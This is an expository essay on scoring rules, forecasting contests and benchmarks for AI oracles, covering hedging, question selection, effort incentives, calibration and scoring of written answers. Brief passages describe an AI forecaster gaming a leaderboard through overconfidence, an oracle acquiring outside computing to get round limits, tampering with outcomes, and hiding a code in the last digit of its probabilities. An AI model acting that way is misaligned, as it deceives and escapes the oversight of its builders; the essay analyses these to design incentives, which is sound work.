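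Sempere and Lawsen simulated a less extreme contest with five numerical questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time by reporting two of them as wider than they were. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful players were skilled forecasters who changed their report closest to 50% to either 0 or 1 at random. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a real contest in 2022, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

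Adding questions to a contest can reduce the incentive to misreport, because luck averages out. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the benefit of misreporting on one question fell sharply after about ten questions. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no number of events guarantees that contestants become truthful. Its counterexample has one well-informed forecaster facing rivals who know nothing and report 0.5 on every event.

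Suppose the informed forecaster correctly believes that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way. If it always reports 0.9, it beats a constant 0.5 on the Brier score only when more than 70% of the events go as expected. If it reports 0.7, it needs only more than 60%. Reporting 0.7 worsens its expected score, but its expected lead is still large and a bad run is less likely to make it lose. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team running down the clock when it leads near the end. They show that moving halfway towards 0.5 beats any nearly truthful report in this setting if there are enough events and the rivals are also nearly truthful.

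However, the gain from hedging shrinks quickly as the number of events grows. With ten events, hedging from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning outright from 93.0% to 98.7%. With twenty, it raises that chance from 98.9% to 99.96%. The theorem shows that truthfulness does not become optimal in the long run, but a forecaster with even a slight preference for honesty would have little reason to hedge in a very long contest.

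Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters in a contest will both be roughly truthful if each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the other's reports and about the outcomes. A slightly better score then raises the chance of winning by a roughly constant amount, so a forecaster that maximises its chance of winning also nearly maximises its score. These conditions tend to fail when there are many events, because the gap between the scores of a better and a worse forecaster grows.

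Organisers can avoid the problem by running a lottery that gives more tickets for better scores. Metaculus uses a related method, dividing the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. It calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The number of questions matters because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the method also rewards more variable scores. As questions accumulate, a good forecaster's squared mean grows much faster than the variance, and the effect of the variance becomes negligible. A forecaster no better than the rest has an expected total near zero, so the effect does not fade in the same way.

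Ranking forecasters against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes drew few forecasts in its first round, and the organisers then began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had been commenting less because it was better for him not to share.

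The same incentives apply to AI systems if developers adopt whichever one tops a benchmark. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest system would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. A system that assumed one winner in all its answers would do very badly half the time, but it would have a much better chance of coming first. They think it unclear whether current models do this, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. Even if no system does this, the top scorer among many overconfident systems is likely to have been lucky. Testing on several separate periods, with forecasts made at different dates, would expose most of these lucky systems.

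### How AI benchmarks choose their questions

An AI benchmark usually requires an answer to every question, so its designers choose which questions get answered. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. AI agents with web access started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies, and turned them into 14,073 forecasting questions with precise resolution criteria.

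Other agents then rated each question. It had to be "great" on both clarity and quality, where quality meant that more research and better judgement should lead to a better forecast. An agent also had to be "very certainly" able to resolve it later. After these filters and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine. Regulation and policy made up 22.5% of them, diplomacy over the Gaza war 8.1%, and elections only 1.9%. Expert forecasters who rated a sample accepted about three-quarters and called most of the rest trivial or uninteresting.

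These filters make sense for comparing forecasters, and stronger models did score better on the filtered questions, but they make the benchmark a poor guide to how an oracle would do on everything people might ask. A question about an obscure official decision is likely to fail the resolvability test because an agent could not easily find out what happened, though a town council may care about that decision a great deal. The answers were also lopsided, with 70.6% resolving as "no". Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as "no", so a forecaster that had learned only that institutions are slow would score quite well on them.

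Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the events, but many benchmarks choose or write them afterwards, which can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test that includes only resolved questions, the answer has to be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. They recommend using only questions whose answers would have been known by the time of the test, whichever way they resolved.

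Writing questions from old news stories causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand: whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way, though they admit the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

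Topics can be just as uneven. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, describes drawing 1,000 questions at random from a much larger bank. Random drawing stops the designers from choosing the questions they prefer, but the sample can only include questions already in the bank. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the bank's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates.

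### Who sets the weights

Weighting all questions equally is also a choice, and it has effects that designers may not intend. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance each. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses, and its average Brier score is about −0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores −0.15 instead of −0.25 on the coin tosses, so it wins with an average of about −0.10. Many people would prefer the first forecaster if the rare events were floods or bank failures.

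Weighting the questions can reverse the result. The first forecaster gains 0.0475 on each rare event and the second gains 0.10 on each coin toss, so the first comes out ahead if a rare event counts for more than about 2.1 coin tosses. Neither the Brier score nor the log score determines whether it should. Metaculus does weight some tournament questions differently, but typically because they are highly correlated with others in the tournament, not because of how much anyone needs the answer.

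Whoever chooses the weights has to choose them before the outcomes are known, because weights that depend on the outcome can make a proper score improper, as happens with skill scores. Suppose builders count a disaster forecast ten times as much if the disaster occurs. An oracle that believes the disaster has a 5% chance would then get its best expected Brier score by reporting about 34%. Good Judgment Open's old rule had the same flaw, because it gave more weight to the early days of a question if the question resolved early.

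Question weights fixed in advance still affect an oracle's accuracy, because they determine which forecasts a system with limited capacity or research time gains most by improving. For example, a town that wants forecasts of floods, late buses and the mayor's re-election has to decide how much each kind of forecast counts toward the score. An honest oracle would report its beliefs under any weights, but it would have reason to study rivers more closely under some weights and bus timetables under others.

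## Paid forecasters: how much effort a score buys

A forecaster that has never looked at a river gauge can still be honest about tomorrow's flood risk. If it believes the probability of a flood is 0.5, a strictly proper rule gives it the best expected score for reporting 0.5, even if it investigates no further. Learning more takes resources, such as a survey, an expert's afternoon or a run of a computer model. A forecaster that maximises its score minus the cost of these resources uses them only when it expects them to raise its score by more than they cost.

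### What a piece of evidence is worth

An honest forecaster with belief *q* expects a score of G(q). Suppose it could look at some evidence that would change its belief to *q′*. It does not know yet what *q′* will be, but it can average over the possibilities, so it values the evidence at

E[G(q′)] − G(q)

Suppose a forecaster has a belief of 0.5 and sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer. The signal will move the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and *G* has the same value at both. The expected score rises from −0.25 to −0.16 under the Brier score, a gain of 0.09, and from −0.693 to −0.500 under the log score, a gain of 0.193.

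This value is never negative. The average of *q′* must equal *q*, because a forecaster that expected the evidence to raise its belief should have raised it already. On a strictly convex curve, the average height of points on both sides of *q* is greater than the height at *q*, so any evidence that might move the belief has some value. Under the Brier score, that value is the variance of *q′*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining and eliciting forecasts, also describes the value of an update as what a forecaster with the new belief would lose by still reporting the old one. For an update from 0.5 to 0.8, that loss under the Brier score is 0.3², or 0.09 again.

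The same signal raises the expected score less when the forecaster is already fairly sure. Starting from 0.9, good news raises its belief to 0.97 and bad news lowers it to 0.69. The gain is 0.015 under the Brier score, a sixth of its earlier value, and 0.073 under the log score, more than a third of its earlier value. Under the zero-one score, which only checks whether the forecaster favoured the right side, the gain is zero because even bad news leaves the forecaster on the same side.

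Giving an oracle a score for skipping questions can have a similar effect. Under the Brier score, an oracle that gets −0.09 for skipping a question will answer only when it is at least 90% confident. So a signal that moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.8 does not improve its score, because it would skip the question either way.

Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant multiplies the value of all evidence by that constant but doesn't change the best report. If the 80% signal costs 0.1, a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 won't buy it under the Brier score, where it gains them 0.09, but will buy it if the builders double the score, because the gain is then 0.18. The gain under the log score is 0.193, but this doesn't show that the log score buys more effort, since the builders could triple the Brier score and raise its gain to 0.27. As a share of the gain from complete certainty, the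 signal earns 36% under the Brier score and 28% under the log score.

Multiplying an AI's score by a larger number gives it more reason to put effort into its forecasts, and its builders might choose a very large multiplier because points cost them no money. But a larger multiplier also raises the reward for tampering with the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, argues that scoring rules should encourage learning as well as discourage manipulation.

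### An expert who pays for coin flips

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) calculates how much research a forecaster does under different scoring rules when it can keep gathering evidence. An expert must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and today it can flip the coin as often as it likes at a cost of *c* per flip. After *n* flips and *k* heads, its belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the first flip moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3.

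Under the Brier score, the next flip is worth q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². The first is worth 0.028 and the second 0.014. Suppose each flip costs 0.001 and the expert looks only one flip ahead. If heads and tails alternate, it stops after 13 flips. If every flip lands heads, it stops after seven, with a belief of 8/9. (An expert that planned further ahead would pay for an eighth flip too, because a tail would make a ninth worth buying. Neyman and colleagues prove that such planning makes almost no difference when flips are cheap.)

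For any smooth rule, the expert stops after roughly

√( p(1 − p) G″(p) / 2c )

flips, where *p* is the coin's true bias and G″ measures how sharply the graph of *G* curves. The square root makes precision expensive. Four times the score buys only twice as many flips, and since the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, halving the error takes a score sixteen times as large.

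To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues adjust each one so that reporting 0.5 scores zero and an expert who knows the bias exactly scores 1 on average. This multiplies the Brier score used here by 12 and the log score by about 5.2. An expert paid by the adjusted Brier score flips the coin more times than one paid by the adjusted log score if the bias is between about 0.32 and 0.68, and fewer times otherwise. The Brier score leads to about 8% more flips for a fair coin, while the log score leads to over 50% more when the bias is 0.9.

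Their "incentivization index" combines all this into one number:

Ind = ∫₀¹ ( x(1 − x) / G″(x) )^(1/4) dx

As the cost c of a flip approaches zero, the expert's average error approaches 0.95 × Ind × c^(1/4), so a lower index (Ind) means a smaller error. The index is 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.253 for the best possible rule. When a flip costs a ten-thousandth of the perfect expert's pay, the average errors are about 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

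Those gaps are small, but the fourth root makes them expensive to close. To match the best rule's average error, the builders would have to pay about 13% more under the log score and nearly 50% more under the Brier score.

The ranking of the rules depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. For each way of weighting errors, the table gives each rule's precision relative to the best rule, where 1 means as precise as the best rule.

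| What the builders want to keep low | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| Average squared error | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| Average fourth power | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Average sixteenth power | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Average sixty-fourth power | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

The best rule for the average error curves even more steeply near certainty than the log score does. For reports above one half, its G″ is proportional to x^(1/5)(1 − x)^(−7/5), compared with 1/(x(1 − x)) for log. The best rule for builders who care only about avoiding very large errors gives (5/9)(48x⁴ − 128x³ + 96x² − 11), where *x* is the probability the expert gave to what happened. Under that rule, the spread of the expert's errors is the same for every coin, and the expert has little reason to find out whether a probability is 98% or 99%.

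The formula for the error is exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, though simulations with more expensive flips gave similar results. The formula also assumes that all biases are equally common. An oracle that mostly faced near-certain events would presumably do more research under the log score than these averages suggest.

Coin flips are a reasonable model of real forecasting. Neyman and colleagues point out that weather services run a computer model between 5 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. If rain appears in 60% of the runs, the forecast is roughly 60%. Each run takes about the same amount of time, energy and computing, and an extra run improves the forecast much as an extra coin flip does.

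### Rules built to reward work

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Hartline, Li and colleagues consider a simpler choice, in which the forecaster does either one piece of research or none. They also limit the payment to between 0 and 1, which rules out the log score because it has no lower bound, however it is scaled. Among the remaining rules, they look for the one that rewards research most.

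The best rule has a V-shaped *G* with its point at the forecaster's belief before it does any work. If that belief is 0.5, the rule amounts to the zero-one score, which pays 1 for backing the right side. The 80% signal raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. The Brier score with 1 added also runs from 0 to 1, but its gain is still only 0.09.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the gain under the Brier score is never less than the square of the best possible gain, and 0.09 is exactly the square of 0.3. The shortfall is proportionally greater for weak evidence. A signal that is right 51% of the time yields a gain of 0.01 under the V-shaped rule and 0.0001 under Brier.

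The V-shaped rule rewards effort so well because none of its reward goes to fine distinctions. Mixing in a small amount of the Brier score makes the rule strictly proper with almost no loss of effort, but the reward for reporting the exact number is then also small. If Brier makes up 1% of the mixture, a forecaster that believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 loses only 0.0001 in expected score.

The builders also have to know the initial belief. For a forecaster that starts at 0.9, the V needs its point at 0.9, where the 80% signal is worth 0.06. If the point stays at 0.5, the signal is worth nothing, as with the zero-one score above. If the builders do not know the initial belief, the Brier score is a reasonable choice, because no other bounded rule can beat it by more than a factor of 32 in the worst case, although a factor that large makes this a weak guarantee.

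The person paying usually won't know what research costs the forecaster, either. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies bounded payments when only the forecaster knows its cost. In *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025), the person paying finds a good rule by trial over many rounds with the same forecaster.

Averaging separate scores for several questions can motivate much less work than another scoring rule with the same maximum payment. Suppose a forecaster gives two unrelated questions a probability of 0.5 each, and research has a 50% chance of settling each one. If the forecaster is paid the average of two V-shaped scores, research raises the expected score by 0.25. Hartline and colleagues show that in symmetrical cases like this it is best to score the forecaster only on the question where it learned most. Research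 settles at least one question three times in four, so under this rule it raises the expected score by 0.375. However, the forecaster then has no reason to be careful about the other question.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) examines two other ways to link questions. One adds up separate scores and cuts the total off at a minimum and a maximum, which can make the rule improper if its designers are careless. The other, a threshold rule, pays only if the overall result is good enough.

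An extreme threshold rule shows the strength and the weakness of linking. Suppose there are ten even-odds questions, and researching a question costs 0.08 and reveals its answer. If each correct answer earns 0.1, research raises expected pay by only 0.05 per question, which is less than it costs, so the forecaster does none. If ten correct answers earn 1 and anything less earns nothing, researching all ten leaves a profit of 0.2, while guessing earns about 0.001 on average, so the forecaster researches every question. But if one of the ten answers is impossible to discover, researching the other nine costs 0.72 and earns an expected 0.5, so the forecaster does no research.

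### A free forecast to copy

Everything so far measures effort from the forecaster's own starting belief, but a forecaster can often start from somebody else's work. ForecastBench, the public benchmark for AI forecasters, takes half of each round's questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models in its tournament receive the current market forecast along with the question, while baseline models do not.

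*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by returning that price unchanged. The benchmark's index is the same square-root score as before, out of 100 and adjusted for difficulty. Prices on the day forecasts were due had an average penalty of 0.0769. The prices in the prompts were ten days older, and their average penalty was 0.0076 higher, at 0.0845. The square root of that is 0.2907, so a forecaster who copies the price scores 70.93.

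In August 2026, 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored at or below that line. The superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting record, scored 4.67 points above it, and Cassi, the best-placed AI system in the analysis, scored 5.67 points above it.

Dominus also examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts and reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price and that none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the method subtracts the penalty of a later price that no prompt contained. The figure of 442 therefore probably overstates how many would have done better by copying the price they were shown. The count of 204 uses the older price and does not have this problem. These results come from one forum post with public code and deserve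 less confidence than those of a replicated study. Vaticinus Research (2026), in an unreviewed preprint that uses a different measure, likewise finds that language models add almost nothing to the market price.

The benchmark's own baseline models give the clearest comparison because they answer the same questions with and without seeing the price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Even the models that saw the price would have scored higher by repeating it.

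A respectable score is weak evidence that a forecaster did any work. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, always saying 0.5 would have given an average Brier penalty of 0.25. Copying the market price on the due date would have lowered the penalty by 0.150, to 0.100. The superforecasters' skill and research lowered it by another 0.017, to 0.083.

The forecasters behind the low-scoring entries may have worked hard. A forecaster can do a great deal of research and only rediscover what traders already know, or wrongly move away from an accurate market price. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, as Dominus acknowledges. One of the top thirty entries had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, but nobody outside the team that entered it knows how it produced them.

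Reporting each forecaster's lead over the price would show what the forecaster had added. But it would not make anyone work harder, because subtracting a penalty that the forecaster cannot affect leaves the value of evidence unchanged. To get more research, the builders would have to multiply the lead by a factor greater than one or make research cheaper.

### Too much effort

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about the opposite failure, that an oracle might acquire resources to answer better. A strictly proper score does nothing to prevent this. By the value-of-evidence formula, evidence that might change the oracle's belief always has a positive value, so an oracle that loses nothing by doing research has no reason to stop until it is certain.

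After a thousand flips of a fair coin, learning the coin's exact bias would improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.00025. If flipping takes no effort, the forecaster still has a reason to continue. Scaling the score down would not remove that reason, because a thousandth of a positive gain is still positive.

One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each unit of computing the oracle uses. The oracle then stops by itself, as the expert with the coin does, and computes more on questions where research is more useful. The penalty does not distort its answer, because it depends only on how much computing the oracle used. However, the penalty applies only to computing that the builders can measure. An oracle that could borrow machines elsewhere would lose no points for using them, so the penalty would give it a reason to prefer them.

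The builders can fix in advance how much computing each question may use, without having to put a value on computing. The oracle then does the best it can within that limit. The limit wastes computing on easy questions, because the oracle has no reason to leave any of its allowance unused, and it can stop work on a hard question while more research would still be valuable. With a limit of ten flips on a coin that seems fair, an eleventh flip would be worth 0.0015. The oracle would therefore gain by evading the limit, so the builders have to enforce it by controlling the hardware.

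Time limits are weaker on their own. In an hour, one computer can run a weather model a few times and a thousand can run it thousands of times, because the runs do not depend on one another. An oracle with a deadline but no limit on computing would have more reason to acquire machines, since it could not make up for a shortage by working longer. A deadline is still useful alongside a computing limit, because it restricts how long the oracle can spend gathering evidence by means other than computing.

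The builders could also stop rewarding precision they do not need. If they make the graph of *G* a straight line between 0.95 and 1, the oracle cannot expect a better score from evidence that can only move its belief within that range, so it has no reason to keep working to get from 0.96 to 0.999. But all reports in that range then have the same expected score, so a reader deciding whether a dam is safe could not rely on the difference between a report of 0.96 and one of 0.999.

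## Weather forecasts and written answers: how fine an answer must be

An oracle can give a coarse answer because it has little information, because it has to round the answer, or because the question groups together outcomes that the reader wants to tell apart. A proper scoring rule penalises lack of information and rounding, but not a question that groups outcomes too coarsely. Builders can calculate the penalty for rounding in advance.

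### Calibration is not enough

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Both are calibrated, because their stated probabilities match the frequencies. But the forecaster who always says 50% has an average Brier score of −0.25, and the other has −0.09.

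Allan Murphy explained such differences in 1973 by splitting the average Brier score into three terms. To derive them, group the days by the forecaster's report. If it rains with frequency *f* on the days with report *P*, the average score for that group is −f(1 − f) − (P − f)², by the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this step to Sanders. If *b* is the overall frequency of rain, the average of f(1 − f) over all days is b(1 − b) minus the variance of *f*. So

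average Brier score = −b(1 − b) + average of (f − b)² − average of (P − f)²

The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty of the weather and is the same for every forecaster. The average of (P − f)² measures miscalibration. The average of (f − b)² measures how well the forecaster separates wetter days from drier ones. Meteorologists usually call this "resolution", but the newer name "discrimination" is clearer because it avoids confusion with a resolver's decision.

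| Forecasts for the same 100 days | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | −0.25 | +0.16 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 100% or 0% instead | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 90% and 10% swapped | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.64 | −0.73 |

The last row shows that discrimination ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible discrimination. Anyone who knew to reverse the forecasts could use them, but the miscalibration term brings the forecaster's Brier score down to −1.

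If builders asked only for calibration, an oracle could report the base rate every time, which would tell them very little. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the overall frequency is always a calibrated forecast. He also proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three terms, one of which measures discrimination. Under the log score, this term adds 0.368 for the forecaster who says 90% or 10%, raising its average score from −0.693 to −0.325.

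Bröcker also shows that better-informed forecasters have at least as much discrimination under every such rule. He counts one forecaster as better informed than another if it could imitate the other by adding noise to its own forecasts. If the forecaster in the example reversed a quarter of its forecasts at random, they would be right 70% of the time instead of 90%, so it is better informed than a calibrated forecaster who says 70% or 30%. When neither forecaster could imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the rule. A better-informed forecaster can also score worse because it is miscalibrated. The forecaster who says 100% or 0% beats a constant 50% under the Brier score but has a log score of minus infinity.

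### Rounding

Suppose an oracle believes that an event has a probability of 0.4% but may report only whole percentages. Reporting 0% makes its expected Brier score worse by 0.004², or 0.000016, than reporting 0.4% would, and reporting 1% makes it worse by 0.000036. Reporting 1% makes its expected log score worse by 0.0024, and reporting 0% makes it infinitely worse. The best whole percentage is therefore 0% under the Brier score and 1% under the log score.

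Under the Brier score, an oracle does best by choosing the permitted answer nearest to its belief. If the builders divide the probability scale into *n* equal parts and permit only the midpoints, this rounding worsens the expected score by an average of 1/(12n²) when beliefs are spread evenly across the scale.

Real beliefs are not spread evenly, and real forecasters may not know enough for fine answers to matter. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the probability scale into two, three or seven equal ranges, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its range, and measured how much the Brier penalty grew on each question.

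| Permitted answers | Most information per answer | Average Brier cost, beliefs spread evenly | Mean increase in penalty, all forecasters | Mean increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.021 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 0.009 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 2.8 bits | 0.002 | 2% | 40% |
| 101 (whole percentages) | 6.7 bits | 0.000008 | – | – |

The figures for superforecasters are very large partly because their penalties were small before rounding, and even a small increase can triple a small penalty. Their median increases were 142%, 55% and 10%. Still, the best forecasters lost the most from rounding, and an oracle good enough to be worth building would presumably be more like them than like the average participant.

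Rounding can also improve an overconfident forecaster's score. Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven ranges and rounded the most extreme forecasts to the midpoint of the outermost range on their side. The median question's score improved slightly under the Brier score and by 7.5% under the log score. Nearly a fifth of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and the researchers had to change these before they could use the log score.

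Builders can check how precise an oracle's forecasts really are by rounding its past forecasts more and more coarsely until the score becomes significantly worse. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes this method. One version rounds the odds instead of the probabilities, so that 0.1% and 1% remain distinct.

Using words instead of numbers loses more information, because readers interpret the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the written report to President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

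Armstrong's oracle, which can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", would avoid this problem if its builders assigned each answer a probability and used the Brier score. If "no" counts as 1/6, "undetermined" as 1/2 and "yes" as 5/6, the oracle does best by answering "undetermined" only when the probability it gives to "yes" is between 1/3 and 2/3, so it can no longer give that answer to every question.

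*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends so few answers because they leave less room for hidden messages. A proper score does little by itself to prevent such messages. If an oracle reports probabilities to three decimal places, it can use the last digit as a code that carries 3.3 bits per answer. This worsens its expected Brier score by at most 0.00008, a loss that an oracle with any aim besides its score could easily accept.

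Rounding to whole percentages removes that digit, but readers who need finer answers can ask again. Seven yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is the probability above 50%?", can locate a probability to within one percentage point. A limit on how much information the oracle can pass out of its box therefore has to cover the number of answers as well as the size of each.

### Three temperature ranges or thirty

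Builders also have to choose how finely a question divides the outcomes. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature could cover three ranges of ten degrees, from −5 to 25 °C, or thirty ranges of one degree. The log and Brier scores are strictly proper for both, so strict propriety doesn't determine which division to use.

A farmer worried about frost would learn little from the three ranges, because the coldest runs from −5 to 5 °C and includes nights with and without frost. Thirty ranges would tell the farmer whether to expect frost, but would also reward the oracle for distinguishing 17 degrees from 18, which makes no difference to the crop. The best question for the farmer has only two outcomes, above and below freezing.

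Raw log scores for the two divisions are not comparable. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to each of the five one-degree ranges between 13 and 18 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 16.5. Over thirty ranges, the forecaster scores ln 0.2, or −1.61. Over three ranges, the same forecaster gives 0.6 to the range from 15 to 25 and scores −0.51. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each of the three ranges 1/3 would score −1.10, which looks better than −1.61. It makes more sense to compare each score with that of an equal split over the same ranges. The informed forecaster scores 0.59 higher than an equal split over three ranges and 1.79 higher over thirty.

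The log score also gives no credit for near misses. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.1 to the correct range, 16 to 17 °C. One puts the remaining 0.9 on 17 to 18 °C, and the other puts it on −5 to −4 °C. Both score ln 0.1, because the log score uses only the probability given to the range that occurred. Both also get the same Brier score, −1.62 summed over the thirty ranges.

The ranked probability score distinguishes them. It treats the forecast as answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary, such as "Will it be below 10 degrees?", and adds up their Brier scores. The forecaster who was one degree too high is wrong only about the boundary at 17 and scores −0.81. The other forecaster is wrong about 21 boundaries and scores −17.01. The sum is proper because an honest forecast maximises the expected score for every boundary.

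The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses every possible boundary instead of a fixed list:

CRPS = −∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, and I(x) is 1 if the actual temperature is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The score is in degrees. The penalty for naming one temperature with certainty is its distance from the actual temperature, so a forecast that is two degrees off gets a penalty of 2.

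In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert also splits this score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, using forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. After he removed a constant warm bias, the average penalty was 0.138 degrees. Recalibrating the forecasts lowered it only to 0.136, so they were already well calibrated. Always forecasting the historical spread of temperatures gave a penalty of 0.215, while a simple forecast based on the previous summer gave 0.179. When he used that simple forecast as the reference instead of the historical spread, over half of the apparent discrimination remained. He fitted and tested these forecasts on the same 27 summers, so the numbers are only an illustration.

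The ranked scores need outcomes with a natural order, and somebody has to choose the scale. If river levels are scored in metres, forecasting 1 metre when the river reaches 2 counts as much as forecasting 5 when it reaches 6, although the town may flood only in the second case. Builders can give some boundaries between levels more weight than others, but they have to base the weights on what readers need. Candidates in an election have no natural order, so a forecast that favours the wrong candidate can count as a near miss only if somebody defines a distance between the candidates.

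### Turning prose into statements

A written answer has no fixed list of outcomes, so somebody has to create one before a proper scoring rule can apply. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, do this with a language model. They use peer grading, in which students review one another's homework, and treat the instructor's review of the same homework as the correct answer. Their method, ElicitationGPT, works as follows:

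1. The model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The frequency of agreement becomes the prior probability for that point.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way, with "not applicable" for points the student does not discuss.
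4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's. It treats "not applicable" as a report of the prior probability.
5. The method combines the scores for the separate points, for example by averaging them.

For each point, Wu and Hartline use the V-shaped rule that rewards research strongly. Suppose 20% of submissions have an error in the base case. In the version of the rule that Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, give, a student scores 1 for correctly reporting an error and 0.625 for correctly reporting that there is none. Reporting an error that isn't there scores 0.375, missing a real one by calling the base case correct scores 0, and silence scores 0.5. Always claiming an error and always denying one both average 0.5, so guessing is no better than silence. A student who reads the homework and knows the answer averages 0.7. (Wu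 and Hartline's printed formula swaps the two scores for wrong statements, which would make it profitable to guess "no error". This is presumably a misprint.)

The proof that honesty is best assumes that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows only the prior. Wu and Hartline think this assumption fits their data, but it leaves out the intermediate beliefs that probabilities are meant to express. If a student thinks there is a 30% chance of an error and the prior is 20%, claiming that there is an error gives the highest expected score, 0.56. The rule would reward the student for writing "the base case is wrong" while thinking it is probably right. An oracle that writes "probably" or "there is some risk" needs a method for turning those words back into probabilities.

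The method is partly protected against the language model's mistakes. A student who has not looked at the homework cannot expect any text to score better than "I don't know", however the model misreads it. For students who have looked, Lu and colleagues state that honesty is still best if the model reverses the meaning of a statement less than half the time. The correct answer must also be independent of the report, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) makes explicit. Experts who write reference answers for an oracle should therefore not read its answers first.

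### How well the text scores worked

Wu and Hartline tested four versions with GPT-4 on three university classes of 12 to 24 students. The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most summary points. The table compares that version's ranking of the students with other rankings, where a rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the "direct" method, GPT-4 compared the two reviews and gave a score itself.

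| Rankings compared | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
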